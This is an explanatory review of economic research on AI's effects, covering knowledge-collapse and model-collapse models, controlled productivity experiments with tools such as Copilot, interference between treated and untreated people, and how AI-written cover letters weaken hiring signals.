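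### Learning that helps strangers

Someone who fixes a software bug and posts the solution online helps everyone who later runs into the same bug. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to such shared knowledge when AI advisers give people good answers about their own situations. In the model, a person needs both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation to make a good decision. An investor, for example, has to understand financial markets as well as their own finances and tolerance for risk. Studying improves both kinds of knowledge, and it adds a little to the general knowledge that others will use later. That contribution is an externality, because the person studying isn't paid for it.

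In a simplified example, a good decision is worth 100 and requires being right about both the general subject and one's own case. Shared knowledge lets people be right about the subject 90% of the time. They are right about their own case 50% of the time without studying and 80% if they study, which costs 15. They choose to study because it gives them a 72% chance of a good decision, worth 57 after the cost, compared with 45 if they don't study.

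An AI adviser then makes people right about their own case 75% of the time if they don't study and 85% if they do. Their payoff is 67.5 if they stop studying and 61.5 if they continue, so everyone stops and is 10.5 better off for now. But general knowledge goes out of date when nobody renews it. Once general knowledge is right less than 76% of the time, people are worse off than before they had the adviser.

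People don't start studying again, because knowing one's own case is worth less when general knowledge is poor. Even taking the AI away might not be enough, because studying without it is worthwhile only if general knowledge is right more than half the time. Below that level, people would remain ignorant. A less accurate AI could have served them better. If it were right 60% of the time alone and 82% when combined with study, people would keep studying and gain 1.8, and general knowledge would last. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research from MIT, calls this a "sweet spot" of accuracy.

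In the full model, general knowledge collapses completely only if people cut their effort very sharply when learning becomes less rewarding. Effort e costs e^α/α, and a state with no general knowledge can be stable only if α is below 1.25. Below that value, a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4% when knowledge is scarce. The threshold arises because the reward then varies with the square root of the stock of knowledge, while the effort needed to maintain the stock varies with its square. If effort responds less than that, AI can still erode shared knowledge but can't eliminate it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. The response is probably weaker in professions with compulsory training.

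The critique also questions the assumption that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and his co-authors mention that AI helps design new proteins, so the assumption doesn't hold in every field. When they let AI add to general knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, but it still shrinks unless AI adds a lot. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that adding them would change its stability results.

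Better sharing of what people learn always helps in the model, because it makes further learning more worthwhile. The most drastic remedy is a temporary ban on AI advisers while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. This remedy would be hard to justify without evidence that people respond as strongly as the model requires. Falling activity on question-and-answer sites fits the theory, but it doesn't show how much less people are learning. Sharing through AI may also work less well than sharing between people. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

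People may also lose the ability to adapt. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that people keep this ability by exploring unfamiliar problems and lose it when AI gives them answers. The loss can go unnoticed while their tasks stay familiar. It may outlast the AI use that caused it, because rebuilding the ability takes mentors and habits that have disappeared. The result reverses if AI encourages exploration, for instance by suggesting rival hypotheses for people to test.

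Competition could speed up such losses. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a preliminary model in which each person's use of AI raises the output that employers expect of everyone else. In the model, people rely on AI more than is good for them as a group, and because they use similar systems, they tend to run into trouble at the same time.

### AI trained on AI output

AI systems also depend on shared knowledge, since they learn from what people publish. Developers who train new models on the output of old ones risk model collapse, in which the new models' output becomes less varied and less accurate. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, ask what happens if people know that AI is getting worse but still find it convenient.

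In their model, people work in pairs and share the results. Each can work by hand, use AI or do nothing. In one illustration, with the figures multiplied by ten here, each handmade contribution is worth 22.5 to each member of the pair. Working by hand costs 20 and using AI costs 15. Without AI, everyone works by hand and ends up with 25. The first person to use AI produces equally good work and ends up with 30.

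AI's quality falls as more people use it. When half of them do, an AI contribution is worth only 17.5 to each partner. Someone who uses AI still saves 5 in effort but now loses 5 from the lower quality, so nobody has a reason to switch either way. But the user's partner also loses 5, so everyone ends up with 22.5, less than the 25 they had without AI.

In this example, the average is highest, at 25.3, when one person in eight uses AI, and AI does no net harm until a quarter of people use it. Use goes beyond that because people ignore their partner's loss and the damage to future models. Baumann and colleagues prove more generally that if people would do a task without AI, and some still do it by hand after AI has spread and deteriorated, everyone is worse off than if AI had never arrived.

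Welfare does rise when people use AI for tasks that nobody would do by hand, such as transcribing routine meetings, because even mediocre output is better than none. But people who get used to AI for transcription may also use it for writing that they would otherwise have done better themselves.

All the losses in this model come from the assumption that AI gets worse as more people use it. Developers could prevent much of this decline by labelling AI-generated material and limiting how much of it they use for training. A company whose new AI system was worse than its last could also keep selling the old one, although the old one would gradually go out of date. The model also assumes that AI's work is never better than a person's. If it started out better, its quality could fall somewhat before users lost anything.

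## Controlled experiments and what they hold fixed

The most direct evidence on AI and productivity comes from experiments that compare people who have an AI tool with similar people who don't. In an early experiment, published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the evidence, reports that the ChatGPT users finished 0.8 standard deviations faster (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Graders who didn't know who had used AI rated their work 0.4 standard deviations higher, and the weakest writers gained most.

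Everyone in that experiment worked alone on a task invented for the experiment. Later researchers studied real workplaces, where colleagues, customers and managers can affect the result.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, but only two people were available to train the agents, so some got the tool months before others on the same team. The paper compares how each agent's performance changed after getting the tool with the change over the same months for agents without it.

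Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. A simpler comparison gave 24%, but the agents who got the assistant were already stronger. Less skilled agents improved by 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that their data can't show what happens to wages or total employment. If customers send the same number of questions, resolving 15% more per hour means the company needs 13% fewer hours of work. Whether that leads to higher profits, cheaper software or lost jobs depends on what the company and its competitors do.

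The 15% gain may also be hard to sustain. The assistant learned from past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. Those agents then began following its suggestions more often, even though this made their answers slightly worse. If they contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from, much as in the models of shared knowledge.

Other companies have had different results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an assistant for customer-service staff at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba improved conversations but did not help staff solve customers' problems any better. It also reports signs that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines. Alibaba has also tested an AI agent that conducts chats itself while a worker supervises. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), that trial covered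 647 workers for 17 days in August 2024, and they were paid for each chat whether or not the AI handled it. A company that kept such a system for years would have reason to change both pay and staff numbers.

### Software developers

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments with almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. The researchers counted pull requests, the units of finished work developers submit for colleagues to review.

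| Company | Estimated change in weekly pull requests | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Unnamed company | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The 26% estimate is often quoted without its confidence interval, which runs from a modest gain to a very large one. It also applies only to developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Some 30 to 40% of developers with access never tried it, so the average gain among all those with access was smaller. Junior developers and recent hires seemed to benefit most.

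A count of pull requests can rise just because AI leads developers to split the same work into more pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, avoided this problem by timing tasks that developers had defined in advance. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI.

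Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to developers in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the AI tools dated from early 2025.

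### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten developers from the first experiment and 4% for the 47 new ones, but both estimates are consistent with no effect.

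METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Those who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

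*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% saving on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. This fits METR's explanation, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

Surveys avoid the problem but depend on people's judgement of their own productivity, which was badly wrong in METR's first experiment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026 and by 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered that experiment.

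Microsoft's experiment had a similar problem in 2023 and ended early because developers in the control group asked for Copilot. As more people use AI, it becomes harder to find a comparison group that doesn't.

Researchers can still get people to work without AI for a single short task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem, some with an assistant based on GPT-4.1. According to Imas, AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated people from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14, because the less educated improved more, though both groups improved. Most of the gap returned in a follow-up task without AI.

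None of these experiments used models released in 2026, so their percentages are a poor guide to what current AI can do. Repeating the experiments with newer models wouldn't solve the problem of adding up the results, though.

### The assumption that people don't affect one another

All these experiments assume that one person's result doesn't depend on whether other people have the tool. This is part of what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It can fail badly when people with the tool compete with people without it.

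Suppose 100 people are looking for work in a town with 40 vacancies. Half of them get an AI tool that improves their applications, and 24 of those 50 find jobs, while only 16 of the other 50 do. The employment rates are 48% and 32%, so an experimenter would report that the tool raises the chance of finding a job by 16 percentage points. But if no one had the tool, 40% of each group would have found work, so half of the measured effect is a gain to the people with the tool and half is a loss to the others. If everyone gets the tool, 40 people still find jobs, so total employment doesn't rise.

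In symbols, let p be the share of people in the market who have the tool. Let Y(1, p) be the average result of those who have it and Y(0, p) the average result of those who don't. The experiment measures

Y(1, p) − Y(0, p),

which is 48 − 32 = 16 in the example. The effect of giving the tool to everyone is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0),

which is 40 − 40 = 0. The two are equal if p makes no difference to anyone's result. No number of extra participants would fix the error, because a larger experiment in the same town would only measure the 16 more precisely.

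The assumption that individual gains add up is often reasonable. Imas summarises a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening with 105,934 women. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group. Finding one woman's cancer doesn't make another's harder to find, so these gains should roughly add up, at least where radiologists are as experienced as those in the trial.

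Experiments that measure sales can count customers taken from competitors as gains. Imas describes field experiments in which AI chatbots for customer service raised sales by 16%, some of which may have come from competitors. A study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya found that access to an adviser based on GPT-4 had no average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. Some of the 15% improvement could have come from customers taken from businesses outside the study.

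People affect one another through shared work as well as through competition for customers or jobs. A developer who submits more code gives colleagues more to review, and if those colleagues are in the control group, the extra reviewing slows them down and makes AI look better than it is. Microsoft partly avoided this by assigning about two thirds of its developers by team, so that close colleagues either all had Copilot or all lacked it. The opposite bias can arise if people in the control group pick up tricks from colleagues who use AI.

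Some benefits may appear only when a whole team has the tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave randomly chosen workers at 66 companies an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but their mix of tasks stayed much the same. A typical worker with the tool had only one close colleague who also had it. In another account of the trial, Dillon and colleagues reported that people mostly changed habits they could change alone, not those that required coordination. A whole team with the assistant might have cancelled some of its meetings, so an experiment on scattered individuals can underestimate the gain when everyone adopts the tool.

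### Varying the share of people treated

Researchers can find out whether p matters by changing it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), using a French programme unrelated to AI. Private agencies gave intensive job counselling to young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Earlier studies had mostly found that such programmes helped participants, but critics suspected that the participants who benefited were taking jobs from others.

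The researchers divided the programme's regions into 235 local labour markets and randomly assigned each a share of job seekers to be offered counselling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%). They then chose at random who would get the offers within each area. This gave them two control groups, one competing with counselled job seekers and one in areas with no counselling.

After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same area who weren't offered it. An experiment that compared only these two groups would have counted the whole difference as a benefit of counselling. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counselling. Compared with people in those areas, people offered counselling were only 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, a difference too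 small to distinguish from zero. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, the difference within areas had also disappeared after 12 months.

The evidence of displacement is weaker than retellings of the study often suggest. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and with a narrower definition of a stable job, the loss is 1.3 points and not significant. Displacement should also cause larger losses in areas where more people were counselled. Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect this pattern, but they suspect the experiment was too small to show it. The losses were largest in weak labour markets, as theory predicts, which supports their case. J-PAL puts the loss at 7.7 points where competition for jobs was strongest.

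Helping some competitors doesn't always hurt the rest. David McKenzie and Susana Puerto used a similar two-stage design in Kenya for *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs* (2021). They first chose which markets would have business training, then which traders in those markets would attend. Three years later, trained traders had higher sales and profits, their untrained competitors had no detectable losses, and the markets as a whole seemed to have grown. The Kenyan study of AI advice lacks this comparison between markets.

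Randomised saturation designs vary the share of participants treated. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) cites studies of cash transfers, school choice and tax compliance. The closest equivalents in AI are experiments on systems that recommend vacancies to job seekers. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, tested one on Sweden's largest online job board, using machine learning on people's past clicks. They randomised both job seekers and vacancies, and varied treatment between whole markets. In a later version of the paper, the recommendations raised employment by 0.6% over six months, with little sign that users crowded one another out.

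*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in France with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 workplaces. The researchers designed the recommendations to avoid sending too many people to the same employer. Without this safeguard, a recommender could give each user good advice and still send too many applicants to a few jobs.

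Neither system used generative AI, and no productivity trial of generative AI appears to have varied the share of people with the tool across whole markets. Even the team-based assignment at Microsoft couldn't show what happens to pay or prices when every software company uses Copilot. The design would also be hard to apply to some of the most exposed work. Job seekers in a French town compete mainly with others nearby, but freelance translators compete worldwide, so no town can serve as a control group for them. A freelancing platform might run a similar trial by offering a tool to different shares of translators in different languages.

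Results from hiring illustrate the danger. Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024) found that employers whom a platform encouraged to draft job posts with AI received 5% more applications but were 18% less likely to hire anyone.

### Better stories that are more alike

In some experiments, researchers can measure a collective result without a separate market, because the result depends on how people's work fits together. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked unaided, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing how they were written.

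When writers could get up to five ideas from AI, their stories scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher could develop the story. Less creative writers gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more like one another than those people wrote alone, so the collection lost some variety even though each writer had a reason to accept the help.

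How much that loss matters depends on what the stories are for. Suppose a publisher needs at least one hit from ten manuscripts, and each has a 10% chance of being one. If those chances are independent, the publisher has a 65% chance of success. Now suppose AI raises each manuscript's chance to 15% but makes the manuscripts more alike. At the extreme, where all ten succeed or fail together, the publisher's chance falls to 15%. If the ten are still as varied as seven independent manuscripts, it rises to 68%. The experiment showed that quality rose and variety fell, but its measure of similarity can't be converted into a number of independent manuscripts.

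Later work suggests that the loss of variety came partly from how the AI supplied its ideas. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman repeated the experiment with ideas from ten AI "personas" that had different backgrounds and tastes. The stories were as varied as those that people wrote unaided. Users of ordinary chatbots may not set up such personas, since each user wants one good story and has little reason to care whether it resembles a stranger's.

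Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024). More than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, from AI or from both. Those who saw many AI examples had ideas that were no more creative individually but more varied as a group. The two results are compatible, because seeing examples before thinking of one's own idea is different from asking AI for a plot and writing it up.

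An experiment with a fixed set of stories also leaves out readers' ability to choose what to read. Imas summarises research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel on the book market, where monthly releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell. The thousand most successful new books in each category were still better than before, although the top hundred were not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50% more surplus from the larger selection, since they can ignore most of the bad books.

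### What people would pay to keep AI

GDP leaves out most of the benefit that people get from free chatbots. To estimate that benefit, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives a consumer surplus of roughly $97 billion a year, the figure they published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025.

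Each respondent was imagining a month without AI in which everyone else still had it. Asking about that situation is sensible for a product such as breakfast cereal, but an experiment on social media showed that it can be misleading.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if they were the only ones leaving, which the usual method would count as large benefits from the apps. The researchers then asked about a plan in which the other students at their university would leave too. On average, users would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to be off TikTok and $10 for everyone to be off Instagram. Much of the money they had first asked for was compensation for being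 left out.

AI could produce the same pattern wherever people use it to compete. In the earlier example of application letters, an able worker kept 90 before AI and 78 once everyone used it. If she alone then gave it up, she would keep only 70, so she would ask for 8 to do so. A survey would therefore value AI at 8 for her, although its arrival left her 12 worse off. A weaker worker would ask for 18, which is what he actually gained. The average benefit in the survey would be 13 per worker, but the true average is 3.

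Many uses of AI involve no rivals, such as asking a chatbot to explain a medical letter or plan a week's meals. The benefit to one person doesn't shrink when the neighbours do the same, so the values people place on these uses can be added up. The $97 billion also leaves out benefits to people who don't use AI, such as those who download free software written with its help. So the estimate could be too high or too low, and correcting it would require knowing how much of the $98 comes from fear of falling behind.

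Researchers could find out by asking the second question as well. Students graded against one another would be good people to ask. They could say how much they would want to be paid, or would pay, for everyone on their course to give up AI for a term. No published study appears to have asked people to value generative AI in this way.

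## Evidence from hiring on applications and credentials written with AI

On the freelancing platform Freelancer.com, an applicant for a coding job sends a price and a short letter. Before ChatGPT, the average letter was 89 words and took about a minute and a half to write, including reading the job description. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used the platform's records to find out what employers learned from these letters and what they lost when AI could write them. The records cover 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

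### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter on nine questions. Five asked whether the writer had engaged with the particular job, for example by showing an understanding of its goal, and these counted double. The other four concerned general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A letter nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on the first five. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

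Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where the winning bid averaged $113. Galdin explains in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so anything they can learn beyond the price is valuable. A tailored letter was a sign of effort, since workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters. When hired, those workers were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

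By the spring of 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only $15. Letters written with the platform's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT, and the longer a worker spent on one, the lower it tended to score. Scores varied more than before, but tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. The time spent on the application still did, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer infer it from the letter.

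The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, so each application had less than half its earlier chance of winning the job. AI may not explain all of that increase, but a worker who saves a minute on each cover letter gains little if she has to send twice as many.

### Who gets the work and how much is lost

The platform doesn't record workers' ability, so none of this shows whether employers now hire weaker workers. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' behaviour, using a version of Spence's model in which more able workers put more effort into their letters. The inference works only while letters are informative, so they estimated the model on data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market with letters that told employers nothing, so that employers chose by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation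 and country. Using the earlier data also excluded AI's other effects, such as faster coding or changes in the jobs that employers post.

| | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| How often employers hire the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| How often employers hire the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Hires per job, leaving out abandoned posts | −1.5% |
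| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

In this simulation, reputation and the other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, so employers rely more on price. More able workers tend to have higher costs. Workers with both high ability and high costs lose the most, and employers hire them 24% less often.

The simulated loss of letters changes who gets hired far more than it changes total surplus. Suppose an employer values an able coder's work at $200 and a weaker coder's at $180, and the job takes time and effort worth $110 to the able coder and $92 to the weaker one. Hiring the weaker coder reduces the surplus only from $90 to $88, but the able coder loses the job. Workers also save the effort of writing letters, and lower pay roughly compensates employers for weaker hires. The 19% fall in hiring of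 the ablest workers therefore doesn't imply a similar fall in total surplus, which drops by only 1%, although some workers may lose a lot.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loss of information, since employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. It also leaves out any new ways employers might find to screen applicants. Its results depend on how workers' ability relates to their costs. If the most able workers could also do the job at the lowest cost, employers choosing by price would still hire many of the right people.

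### One tool's effect on its users and on the market

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of Freelancer.com's AI writing tool in April 2023. The platform gave the tool only to workers on its more expensive membership plans and didn't announce it in advance. The study compares workers with and without access, before and after the launch, using more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months. It measures how closely a cover letter is tailored to a job by the keywords the letter shares with the job description.

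Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had previously written generic ones. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (on this platform, a message from the employer) by 5.2%. Cui, Dias and Ye call this result only suggestive, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Even if the 5.2% is right, it isn't a gain for the whole market. Workers with access sent about 85% of all applications, yet the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project didn't noticeably change. We would expect this if the tool mostly helped workers get ahead of other applicants.

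The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had previously hired on the platform discounted tailoring the most. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Workers who still wrote their own letters therefore got less credit for tailoring them, an externality of other people's AI use. However, some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which the platform couldn't detect.

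Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score grew by 22%. Bids and pay stayed about the same, in contrast to the 5% fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. But the study covers only the first five months after the launch, when employers could still learn something from letters.

Cui, Dias and Ye suggest that work histories partly replaced the information employers no longer got from letters. The steady rate of completed jobs supports this, but a steady number of hires doesn't show that employers chose equally good people. In the simulation, the number of hires also hardly changes, while the people hired change a lot. If reputation is as poor a guide to ability as Galdin and Silbert estimate, it can replace only a small part of what employers used to learn from letters.

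### When help with writing helps employers

An earlier experiment had much better results. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied nearly half a million jobseekers on another online platform and gave a randomly chosen group software that corrected their spelling and grammar. Employers hired those with the software 8% more often, at 10% higher wages, and were no less satisfied with their work.

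Wiles and colleagues explain this with a model in which good writing makes ability easier to see but isn't itself a signal of ability. A programmer's grammatical errors may have little to do with how well she programs, but they can make it hard for an employer to understand what she has done, in which case correcting the errors helps both her and the employer.

The experiment took place in 2021, with software that could improve what people had already written but couldn't invent a convincing account of why they suited a job. Some of the extra hires may also have taken jobs from applicants without the software. Employers' satisfaction is better evidence of a gain for the market, because employers would have been less satisfied if the software had led them to choose worse people.

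Writing help can clarify or conceal ability, depending on who benefits most from it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) recruited 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each text without ChatGPT, then could rewrite it with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which texts had involved ChatGPT, judged how likely each writer was to have relevant experience.

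By the study's main measures, ChatGPT increased errors of judgement by 4 to 9% on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to small errors. Average squared error barely rose, from 0.30 to 0.31, and the difference could be due to chance. It changed little because ChatGPT mainly made evaluators less sure. They were confidently right about 22% of the texts written without ChatGPT and 19% of those written with it, but they were also confidently wrong slightly less often, at 16% instead of 17%.

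The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Across all the texts, they put the chance that the writer had experience above 60% in 36% of cases where the writer did and 32% of cases where the writer didn't. Weakening a signal this weak can't do much harm, at least when employers have other information.

Evaluators were more accurate when writers from non-English-speaking countries used ChatGPT. In this group, ChatGPT improved experienced people's texts more than inexperienced people's, perhaps because someone who knows a field can tell whether the AI's English expresses what they mean. This may also help explain the result of the résumé experiment, in which only about a fifth of jobseekers came from English-speaking countries.

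### Recruiters at large companies

Freelance jobs last hours or days, and a bad hire does little harm. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied permanent jobs in two experiments for *Labor Market Signals* (2026). In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies then rated the letters without knowing about the experiment.

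Letters written with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters improved most. ChatGPT mainly improved the openings and closings, but recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. It cut language errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview the students who had used it. The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest effect. The students also used the free version of ChatGPT available in 2024, which was far weaker than current models.

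In the second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. They did no better than chance at identifying the ones written with ChatGPT. When told which ones these were, they gave more credit to the best letters written without it. An applicant who writes an excellent letter unaided would therefore benefit if employers could verify that she had done so, because they otherwise discount her letter as much as everyone else's.

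Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results in a model of hiring and estimated that AI-written letters lower efficiency by up to 0.8%. This is close to Galdin and Silbert's 1%, but both figures are estimates from models with strong assumptions, not measured losses of output.

Employers can also use AI to write job posts. Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI may do more good there than in applications, because employers want to inform applicants, whereas applicants want to persuade employers. So far, Wiles and Horton's experiment doesn't support this, since AI help made employers less likely to hire anyone. Cui, Dias and Ye summarise its overall result as more posts but no more matches. This may be because the effort of writing a post used to discourage employers who weren't serious about hiring. Applicants waste time responding to posts from these employers, and measuring how quickly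 employers write doesn't account for that time.

### Grades, essays and degrees

Complaints about AI in education often concern how much students use it rather than whether their work has become less informative, so they aren't necessarily evidence that grades and degrees are losing their value in the same way as letters. Cui, Dias and Ye illustrate the attention the subject receives with a 2024 headline from *The Nation*, "AI Is Taking Over College Admissions". They also cite a 2025 LinkedIn report that job applications had risen 45% in a year. Many people believe AI caused most of that increase, but the figure measures only the increase itself.

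Even a measured rise in grades wouldn't show whether they had become worse at distinguishing between students. Suppose two students used to get 60 and 80 for their coursework. If AI raises the marks to 70 and 90, they still show who did better, and by how much. If it raises them to 80 and 82, much of the difference has disappeared. The average rises by 10 points in the first case and 11 in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to check whether coursework marks have become worse at predicting something that AI can't easily affect, such as marks in a supervised exam. A test of this kind on Freelancer.com showed that tailored letters had stopped predicting good work.

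Experimental evidence suggests that take-home work can hide differences that supervised work reveals. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, most of the gap that AI had closed between more and less educated adults came back when they did a task without it. A teacher who saw only the assisted work would have thought the two groups much more alike than they were. The assisted result is still valid, and it may matter more than the unassisted one to an employer whose staff all use AI.

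Admissions essays are the closest equivalent to cover letters. According to Galdin and Silbert, Mikkel Gandil and Edwin Leuven found in 2022 that essays were an important signal of students' quality in college admissions. If AI weakens that signal, a university that also sees the results of supervised exams would lose less information than one that relies mainly on essays and school coursework. Cui, Dias and Ye warn that the damage could be greater in admissions and in hiring for first jobs than on Freelancer.com, because college applicants and people seeking their first job have no reviews from past clients.

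Employers could come to rely on degrees either more or less. If coursework becomes easier to fake, employers can learn less about a graduate from a new degree. But if cover letters also become less informative, employers may rely more on the remaining evidence, including degrees, as they did with reputation scores on Freelancer.com. Degrees awarded before 2022 might become more valuable, since they were earned without AI. A fall in the number of job advertisements that ask for a degree wouldn't show that AI had devalued degrees, because employers also drop such requirements when they are short of applicants.

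### What employers can use instead

An employer can easily turn to work histories instead of letters, but this makes it harder for newcomers to get started. In Galdin and Silbert's data from after ChatGPT, 84% of applicants had not yet won a job on the platform when they applied. A good letter was one of the few ways they could stand out. Each employer has a reason to prefer someone with a record, but if all employers do, fewer people get the chance to build one.

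Referrals have a similar drawback. A current employee who recommends a friend risks their reputation, so the recommendation is harder to fake than a letter. But people who don't know someone at the company can't get a referral.

Supervised tests give newcomers a chance but take more time. Before ChatGPT, the 29 applicants for a typical coding job spent about 43 minutes in total on their applications, less than a single applicant would spend on a one-hour test. At $5 each, testing the 17 or so applicants an employer seriously considers would cost $85, for a job that pays about $108. The employer could afford to test only three, but might well choose them by work history. Tests make more sense for permanent jobs, where the employer can spread the cost over years. If the tests are unpaid, the applicants least able to spare the time are the most likely to drop out.

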